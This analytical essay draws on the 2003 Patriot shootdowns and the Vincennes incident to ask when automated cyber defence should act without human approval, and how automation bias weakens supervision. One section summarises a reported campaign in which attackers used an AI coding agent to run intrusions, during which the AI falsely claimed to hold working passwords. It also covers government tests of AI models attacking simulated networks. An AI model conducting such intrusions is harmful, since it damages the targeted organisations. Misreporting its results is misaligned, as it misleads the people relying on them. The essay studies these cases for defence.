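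The official wording supports Hawley more than the Post's paraphrase does. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, apparently a copy of a news report from December 2004, quotes the investigators as saying the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors followed. That order amounts to an order to fire only if the battery is on automatic. But the investigators also wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests the director expected to fire very soon even if he had not yet said so. They added, without giving details, that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.

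A person's order led to the launch, but it is still disputed whether he meant it as the final order. The commanders had set a point at which someone would have to decide. If Hawley is right, the director passed that point while he thought he was still preparing to decide, and the second look never happened.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight. He may be right, since White's father said the interceptors destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. To stop them, the director would have had to realise they were in the air, work out that the missile was not real and give the order in roughly that time. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold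 the soldiers responsible.

### The totals, and the Defense Science Board's findings

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricide, the military's term for shooting down or killing one's own side. Three aircrew died. Ding counts 12 engagements, a quarter of them against friendly aircraft, but he includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.

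Patriot did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no ballistic missile that Patriot engaged damaged coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. These results are a reason not to conclude from the two shootdowns that automatic mode was useless. The board itself thought a heavy missile attack would require something like it.

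The board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified. In the published summary, the task force warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and identifies three shortfalls.

The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it. The Army's lessons-learned briefing offers a partial explanation for the failures. In earlier tests, so many systems had challenged the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded. The task force wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a jet whether or not its transponder worked.

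The second was a lack of shared information. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links and software to pass their tracks to one another and agree on what each object was, so a battery could be "very much alone". People tended to assume that the systems did share this information.

The third was the way crews operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This did not suit a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

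These remedies fit the Tornado better than the F/A-18. Better IFF would probably have saved the Tornado, but a ghost track has no transponder to challenge. Isolation was not obviously the problem on 2 April either, since the batteries and the command centre were in contact and grew more confident in the same mistake with each report. Sharing tracks helps when the participants have different evidence, for example when a neighbouring radar has identified the other jet in a pair, but it can do harm when they all have the same bad evidence.

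### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, including the self-defence exception under which the crew had engaged the Tornado. This made Patriot nearly useless for its main job because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. No Patriot launched again in that campaign. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot down, so how much harm the restriction would have done is unknown.

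The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every RAF aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controlling authority after take-off, a check that would have revealed the Tornado's fault if it was already present. He also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit all its Tornado GR4s with a newer IFF system by mid-2007.

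The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and commissioned a human-factors study. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classification of a track. But it did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts.

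One proposal was to move the final decision from the two soldiers in a battery's control van to a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion level. Hawley's 2007 report compares this to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, where more people share the work of building a picture of the airspace. The Army still had to show that the new center would make better decisions, and in time. The naval model does not guarantee good decisions either. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet they had mistaken for an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

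The Army tried out the centre in 2006, along with new software meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. In the exercise, which Hawley's team observed, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the lost tracks and broken network connections that can lead to them. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly omitted the problems with operators and training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced a situation they hadn't been trained for.

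## Time pressure: when a person cannot decide fast enough

The usual argument for automatic fire, and for automatic containment, is that people are too slow. Whether they are depends on four lengths of time:

- d (detection), from the attacker's first move until the defender gets an alert
- h (human decision), from the alert until a person authorises a response
- a (action), from the authorisation until the response takes effect
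- T, from the attacker's first move until serious harm.

A response that needs approval takes effect after d + h + a. If the software has response authority, it doesn't wait for anyone, so the total is d + a. Automatic response therefore helps only where

d + a < T < d + h + a.

Suppose a company's monitoring software takes 5 minutes to notice an intruder, an analyst takes 20 minutes to investigate the alert and approve a response, and isolating the computer takes 1 minute. The response then takes 26 minutes with the analyst and 6 without her.

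| Time to serious harm (T) | With approval (26 minutes) | Automatic (6 minutes) | Does automatic response help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | In time | In time | No, the analyst is fast enough |
| 10 minutes | Too late | In time | Yes |
| 4 minutes | Too late | Too late | No, the harm comes before the alert |

In the last case, the authority to respond faster wouldn't help, because the company doesn't know about the intruder until the fifth minute, when even an instant response would be too late. The company would have to detect intruders sooner or slow them down, for instance by keeping its backups where a stolen office password doesn't work.

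Automatic response helps against attacks that take between 6 and 26 minutes. The width of that range is h, the time a person takes to decide, so faster decisions leave fewer attacks that only software can stop. In the ten-minute case, an analyst who decided in under four minutes could also stop the attack in time. That is realistic if she is at her desk and allowed to act, but not if she has to wake a manager.

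The model assumes that harm happens all at once. If it builds up gradually, as when ransomware encrypts files one by one, a late response can still save the remaining files. The model also leaves out the harm done by acting wrongly and whether a decision made in time is a good one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and wrongly approved the shot. In 1988, an Aegis crew had several minutes and correct data but still shot down an airliner by mistake.

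### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis system had recorded data during the incident, so he could compare it, second by second, with what the crew remembered.

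The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Gulf. The frigate USS Stark had been hit the year before in an attack meant for another target, and American commanders had since told captains not to wait until someone shot at them. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend.

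That morning Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and flew towards the ship.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator has labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Another operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
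| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The airliner sent only a civilian IFF code. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner's track, but he had to move the area where his equipment read IFF replies by hand, and he left it around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. After his report, most of the people tracking the aircraft thought it was an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, William Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard.

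Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For much of that time he was occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. The aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings. Most went out on a military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to listen to the civilian one. The reports of a descent reached Rogers only in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

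Those reports were wrong. Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missile hit it. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have seen this on his console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without looking. He told the investigators he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not display altitude.

Fogarty could not fully explain the error. He called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously bends the evidence to fit it. He also considered whether the petty officer had called out only distances, which were falling, and others had heard them as altitudes.

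Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, gives a different explanation in *The Fog of War*. He says the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline offers some support. It lists a track 4474 about 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that crew members remembered for the airliner, which was actually flying at about 380. But Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships. If Cox is right, Aegis measured everything correctly but still helped to mislead the crew by reusing a track number.

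Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and he recommended no discipline. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been "pivotal" and censured the air-defense officer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. The defense secretary withdrew the censure.

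Another captain judged the same aircraft correctly, which suggests that the shootdown was more avoidable than Crowe's view implies. Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also heard that it was an F-14. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. Carlson's task was easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but he did not have more time. The crew of Vincennes had the few seconds it takes to read an altitude off a console, but they did not have the attention to spare.

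Rogers also created some of the time pressure himself, because a crew that keeps its distance has more time to decide. Cox writes that Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders, to reach the gunboats.

This doesn't mean Aegis should have made the decision. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed the system could recognise types of aircraft, so it had identified the airliner only by recording a civilian code. In automatic mode, the outcome would have depended on the doctrine statements. Aegis would not have fired on Flight 655 under a rule that required a low altitude or a missing IFF reply, but it would have shot the plane down under a rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" within ten miles.

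### How fast intruders move

Most figures on the speed of cyberattacks come from companies that sell protection against them. One such company, CrowdStrike (2026), measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another computer. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

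At 26 minutes, the analyst would respond just before the average intruder breaks out, but too late for the faster ones. But breakout is not yet serious harm. An intruder who has reached a second computer may still have to find the customer database or the backups, so T is often longer than the breakout time. Breakout matters mainly because isolating one computer no longer removes the intruder.

Some criminals break in and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in. The 22 seconds therefore measure how soon the second group could start work, and that work may take much longer.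 Such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Other intruders often stay in a network for months before anyone notices. The median was 122 days in Mandiant's investigations of espionage and of North Koreans working in companies' IT departments. Mandiant says these long cases largely explain why the median across all its investigations rose from 11 days to 14.

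Neither firm sees a random sample of attacks. Mandiant mostly sees attacks serious enough for the victim to need investigators. Both firms also benefit if customers believe they must respond faster.

### Attacks run by AI

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude that can run programs, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and at its peak carried out several operations per second.

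The intrusions took hours. In one example, the AI spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network. The human operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took the AI 2 to 6 hours and the operators 5 to 20 minutes. A defender who noticed either attack in its first few minutes would have had time for a 26-minute response.

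The attackers also had to check the AI's results, because it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic could see only what people did with its own models, and other groups may have worked differently. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Models have improved since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps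 on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

These results show how much a model can do without human help, but not how quickly it works. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. A model that moves from one-hour to two-hour tasks is therefore more capable, but not necessarily faster. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

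### The Army's exercise

In the scenario for the US Army's wargame of April 2026, the adversary's AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), this was a premise, not a finding, so the wargame is not evidence about speed. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, a rewrite of a Breaking Defense report, nevertheless gives its main conclusion as being that defence at human speed may no longer be enough. Axios's list of the companies present includes several that sell automated defences, among them CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne.

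After the exercise, Lt. Gen. Eubank said that the Army has to separate human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed". Part of h is the time an analyst needs to think, but another part may be the time she waits for someone senior enough to approve her request. The Army could remove much of the waiting by letting the analyst on duty decide, without giving software any new authority.

### Many steps, few urgent moments

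One could object that the comparison with missile defence exaggerates the need for speed, because only a few moments in an intrusion are too fast for a person to respond to. Unlike a missile's single flight, an intrusion usually has many stages, so a defender who misses the first may notice a later one. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across several computers and take human experts "many hours, days, or weeks", as AISI puts it.

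Automatic response helps only if the time left after an alert, T − d, is longer than the response takes (a) but shorter than it takes when a person has to decide first (h + a). Suppose a ransomware gang enters a network on Monday, steals an administrator's password on Tuesday, copies files on Wednesday, and deletes the backups and starts encrypting at two on Thursday morning. If the password theft raises an alert, the analyst has more than a day and doesn't need to respond immediately. If the first alert comes when the encryption starts, she is asleep and there are only minutes left.

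Mandiant's median of 14 days seems to support the objection only in part, because those days are mostly d, the time before anyone noticed the intrusion. A slow intrusion gives people time to decide only if they know about it, and in 48 per cent of Mandiant's cases the organisation did not find the first evidence itself. The early steps are often hard to see. CrowdStrike reports that 82 per cent of its detections involved no malicious software, because the intruders used valid passwords and trusted connections. Authority to respond automatically would not have helped before detection either, since there was no alert to respond to.

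Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack backups and login systems so that the victim cannot recover without paying. For such a victim, the serious harm happens when the backups are lost, so T ends then, perhaps well before the first file is encrypted.

The objection still holds against letting software respond without human approval at every stage of an intrusion, but it is weaker if the software may do so only for a few attacker actions that a defender can name in advance, such as mass deletion of backups or bulk encryption. An Aegis crew makes a similar choice when it allows automatic fire in only one sector.

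### Whether AI closes the gaps

An attack run by AI still has to go through the steps, but it may go through them faster. With h + a at 21 minutes, the analyst is too slow only if the alert comes in the last 21 minutes before the harm. Those minutes are less than 2 per cent of an intrusion that takes 20 hours. If an AI did the same work in two hours, they would be about 18 per cent, and if it needed only 20 minutes, the analyst would be too slow throughout. AI therefore weakens the objection, but how much depends on how fast the AI works. The AISI results do not establish that speed, and the attacks by GTG-1002 ran for hours.

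Removing the human attackers would not have made those attacks much faster, because their reviews took at most about a seventh of the time in either example, according to Anthropic's figures. Any further speedup would have to come mainly from the AI working faster or from fewer false claims for people to check.

The number of attacks may overwhelm a company's analysts while each attack is still slow enough for a person to handle. GTG-1002 ran its AI against several targets at once, and the same method could produce many simultaneous intrusions, or many simultaneous alerts in one network. If ten alerts arrive together and one analyst spends 20 minutes on each, she decides on the last one after 200 minutes. Patriot operators face the same difficulty when many ballistic missiles arrive together. CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by adversaries who used AI in 2025 than in 2024, though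 the count includes those who used it only for tasks such as deceiving employees.

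## Automation bias and the limits of human supervision

Someone who has enough time to decide may still approve a machine's mistake, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. People often blame such errors on automation bias, but supervision can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Trust, attention and skill

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission if she isolates a healthy server because the software flags it as infected, and an error of omission if she ignores a strange login because the software raised no alarm. People can make both errors even when they aren't rushed. Kahn and colleagues, in their CSET report, give the example of the UK Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. The software's users didn't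 have to decide within a minute, yet they kept trusting it despite substantial evidence against it.

Loss of vigilance is a failure of attention, so even an operator who deeply distrusts a machine can miss its mistakes when her mind wanders. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill one in without thinking.

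Skill disappears more slowly. Pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls get less practice at flying by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who used to do the work manually, and wondered where their successors would learn them. A security analyst who has only read software-generated summaries of intrusions may be unable to tell when a summary is wrong, even if alert and sceptical.

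People can also disregard a machine that is right, as the crew of Vincennes did with Aegis. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, or disuse. False alarms often cause it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for vulnerabilities. Trust also recovers slowly after a machine has failed.

Shorter shifts might help an operator whose attention wanders, but not one who watches closely and believes everything on the screen. Telling that operator to be more sceptical of the display might help, but it would have been bad advice on the Vincennes, where Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

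### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, where the Army then had its air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. According to Hawley, he wanted to know how to keep operators vigilant in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained of a separate problem, their "absolute trust in automation".

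His request led to the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and observing Patriot training and operations. Vane wanted the team to explain how the Army had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct them again.

The team's answer, which Hawley set out in his 2007 report, begins with "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated functions and left operators to do whatever the system could not handle. They paid little attention to what this work involved, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. When tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, the developers looked for technical fixes and assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

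Patriot crews were poorly prepared to compensate for the system's errors. The Army let them keep believing that the system would not mistake aircraft for missiles, put inexperienced people in key positions, and counted a crew as ready for combat if it performed its drills well. Hawley concludes that by the time the Iraq War began in 2003, crews were inclined to do whatever the system recommended.

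Hawley warns against blaming these operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces their errors to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The operators' role changed a little with each upgrade, so they became supervisors gradually rather than through a single Army decision. When Hawley's team went back through about 20 years of human-factors reports, it found early signs of the same problems in the test results. Reviewers had usually dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

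This explanation is plausible, but the team studied two shootdowns after the fact and had no comparison group of crews who had trained differently. Hawley also had an explanation before the project began, because he had warned about over-reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he wrote that warning 11 years before the shootdowns, so it was not hindsight. Hawley recalls one of the Army's investigators telling him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". He makes a weaker claim himself, that specialists can predict what kinds of error automation will produce, but not how many or when.

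The crews also had reason to trust the computer. An operator who always agreed with it would have been right in nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, but the crews had no way to tell which classifications to doubt.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. This is nearly right for the Tornado, where a person approved the shot but added nothing to the computer's judgement. The choice of mode still matters, though, because in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire if the crew does nothing. Hawley's conclusion also doesn't imply that training will solve the problem. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

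### Experiments with advice on aircraft

Accidents show that people sometimes accept a machine's mistake, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds without time pressure and then ten real ones.

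In most of the real rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after participants had given theirs, and they could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of a change, with other factors held equal, was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it. If so, a short introduction to a new security tool could make analysts trust it more.

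The 23 per cent measures how readily participants changed their answers, but a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. They got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring that. The study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, these civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

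The study finds that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Response to a well-tested adviser | Changed answers nearly twice as often as for one still in testing | Almost no difference |

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, as the first row of the table shows, and so needed advice less. The raw rates of changed answers do not adjust for this. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common.

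Both groups responded in much the same way to an AI and to a human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. On Vincennes, the officer who passed on the false reports that the aircraft was descending was trusting a colleague rather than a computer.

The experiments may understate the problem for a Patriot crew. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. A Patriot operator sees a track that the computer has already labelled, just as a security analyst sees an alert that software has already scored. But the participants were also amateurs with seconds to look and nothing at stake, so the rates could just as easily be too high for trained people.

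### Security analysts and false alarms

A security analyst may start her shift with hundreds of alerts, whereas a Patriot crew may wait all day for one. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports that analysts who face too many alerts can often investigate only some of them and are then more likely to overlook a real attack. This problem is usually called alert fatigue. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the American retailer Target, where security products raised alerts but the company missed them among all the others.

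Agreeing with the computer usually worked for Patriot operators, but a security analyst can ignore most alerts and be right. Suppose she receives 1,000 alerts a day and ten are real. If she dismisses all of them without looking, she is right 99 per cent of the time, and she may not learn about the ten real ones for months. The more common error in her job is therefore dismissing a real alert, which a warning against trusting machines too much would not address.

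However, software that relieves analysts of false alarms could bring back the Patriot problem. Several companies now sell AI agents that investigate alerts and pass on only the serious ones. Suppose such an agent closes 980 of the 990 false alarms but also one of the ten real alerts. The analyst now sees 19 alerts, nine of them real. She has time to investigate each one and good reason to take it seriously. But nobody investigates the real alert that the agent closed, which is an error of omission.

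An analyst may also check the agent's work less carefully as the agent improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for security work, the lesson of Patriot will apply better to a well-filtered alert queue than to the noisy queues analysts complain about today.

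*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in security operations, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern. Earlier research found that these models can miss critical details or give security recommendations that are plausible but wrong. The 25-person study is good evidence of what practitioners fear, but it does not measure how often analysts accept bad recommendations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little empirical work on how such software's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. Applying the aircraft experiments to analysts is therefore an inference.

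Hawley thinks that people must learn through experience when they can trust a system and when to look harder. Analysts have more opportunity to do this than Patriot crews, because they handle real cases every day, while a Patriot crew may never fire in combat. An analyst can learn which of a tool's recommendations tend to be wrong if someone tells her how the cases turned out. If she isolates a colleague's laptop by mistake, the colleague will complain, but she may hear nothing about a real attack that she dismissed.

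### When an approval adds judgement

An approval step makes sense only if the person might say no for a good reason. The Army calls this positive human control. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines it as a decision to shoot or not to shoot that results from conscious problem solving and not from "uncritical acquiescence". But Hawley found that, in practice, developers and users claimed to have achieved it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

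Suppose that security software proposes to isolate 100 computers, of which 90 are infected and ten are healthy. The numbers below are invented.

| Who decides | Infected computers isolated | Healthy computers isolated |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 90 | 10 |
| An analyst who investigates each request | 85 | 2 |
| An analyst who approves everything | 90, but later | 10 |
| An analyst who dismisses everything | 0 | 0 |

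The analyst who approves every request gets the same result as the software alone, but more slowly. Her record doesn't look bad, since 90 per cent of her decisions were right, and it may reassure her managers, who can say that a person checked every case. To judge whether her review is worth the delay, they would need to know how many of the ten wrong requests she stopped.

An analyst who habitually approves or dismisses requests without investigating them may not be at fault. If a proper investigation takes 20 minutes, she can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift. A company that sends her 100 requests per shift has in effect decided that she will approve or dismiss most of them without investigating them. Like the Patriot crews, she would then get the blame for a decision that someone else made when designing the work.

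Crews need more than time. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley writes that they need the technical means to understand the situation and the expertise to interpret what they see. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information that did not come from the computer. An analyst can often get other information, for example by telephoning the employee whose account looks suspicious or checking whether the IT department had planned an update that night. But an analyst who has only the software's score and summary of the case is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

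A longer explanation from the software may not help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An analyst can read the original login record in seconds, so a link to it might be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the login is suspicious.

Requiring approval can still prevent launches that nobody intended. After 2003 the Army gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby, so an officer is now much less likely to launch a missile when he thinks he is only preparing to. But the setting gives him no new evidence about what is on his screen, and it would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had consented to the engagement.

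### The dangerous middle ground

Because people supervise automation so poorly, one could argue that they should not supervise it at all. Engineers would instead improve the automation until it can work alone, or organisations would give it full control now. Hawley and colleagues asked in 2005 why anyone should keep a human supervisor if designers can specify everything a system should do, since a computer would then do it faster and more reliably than a person.

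Hawley argues that most systems are in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. Their designers can't specify everything, because some situations are ambiguous, and a person still has to handle those. But that person has spent most of her time watching, so she may be slow to notice a problem and out of practice when she has to act. Hawley wrote in 2017 that automation would probably stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future. He regards the resulting accidents as "normal" in Charles Perrow's sense, meaning that the system's own characteristics make them inevitable.

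Better automation doesn't necessarily lead straight out of the middle ground. Hawley and colleagues cite research that found more reliable systems do more harm when they fail. The invented figures below show how an improvement could even make things worse if the analyst becomes less attentive as the software makes fewer mistakes.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the analyst catches | Mistakes that get through |
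|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 30 | 20% | 24 |
| 10 | None | 10 |

The software's error rate falls by more than two-thirds between the first row and the second, but more mistakes get through. In the last row the analyst catches nothing, yet fewer mistakes get through than in either of the other rows. This supports the case for giving the software full control, because software that is accurate enough needs no one to approve its decisions, and removing the analyst would save time. Hawley accepts something similar for an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

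It is hard to know which row describes a given system. The Army treated Patriot as if it belonged in the last row, even though the Army's own tests had shown otherwise. A company could make the same mistake by relying on a vendor's figures from other networks. The relevant error rate is the one on the company's own network, including on unusual days, such as when it merges its systems with another firm's.

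Hawley points out that automated systems usually leave people something to do, so giving software full control would not remove them altogether. If software isolates computers by itself, someone still has to notice when it isolates the wrong one and reconnect it. That person no longer delays the response, but may be as inattentive or out of practice as someone who approves requests.

An organisation can also avoid the nearly all-or-nothing choice that Patriot offered by letting the software act alone where its record is good and giving the doubtful cases to an analyst to investigate from the start. According to Hawley and colleagues, effective supervision requires a skilled operator in fairly continuous and meaningful contact with the system, but people often automate work to avoid that contact. Working through 24 doubtful cases in a day keeps an analyst in such contact in a way that clicking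 "approve" 100 times does not.

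## Telling friend from foe, and knowing who attacked

An analyst who takes on a doubtful case has to find out whether the activity is hostile. This is identification, while attribution means establishing who is behind the activity. People often merge the two when they say that defenders must know who is attacking before they respond, but a defender can do either without the other. A hospital may be certain that someone is encrypting its patient records without knowing who. A company may know which employee copied the customer database on Friday evening, but not whether he was stealing it or preparing for a Monday meeting.

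### What a correct reply proves

IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. A correct reply to an encrypted challenge is strong evidence of a friendly aircraft, because an enemy would need the code. Silence is much weaker evidence of a hostile one, because a friendly jet with a faulty transponder is silent too, as the Tornado was in 2003.

Passwords and other login checks do a similar job in a network, and they can mislead a defender in the same two ways.

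| | Gives the right reply | Doesn't give the right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | A jet with a working transponder, or an employee who logs in normally | The Tornado, or an employee who keeps mistyping her new password |
| Enemy | An intruder with a stolen password | An enemy missile, or an intruder who is guessing passwords |

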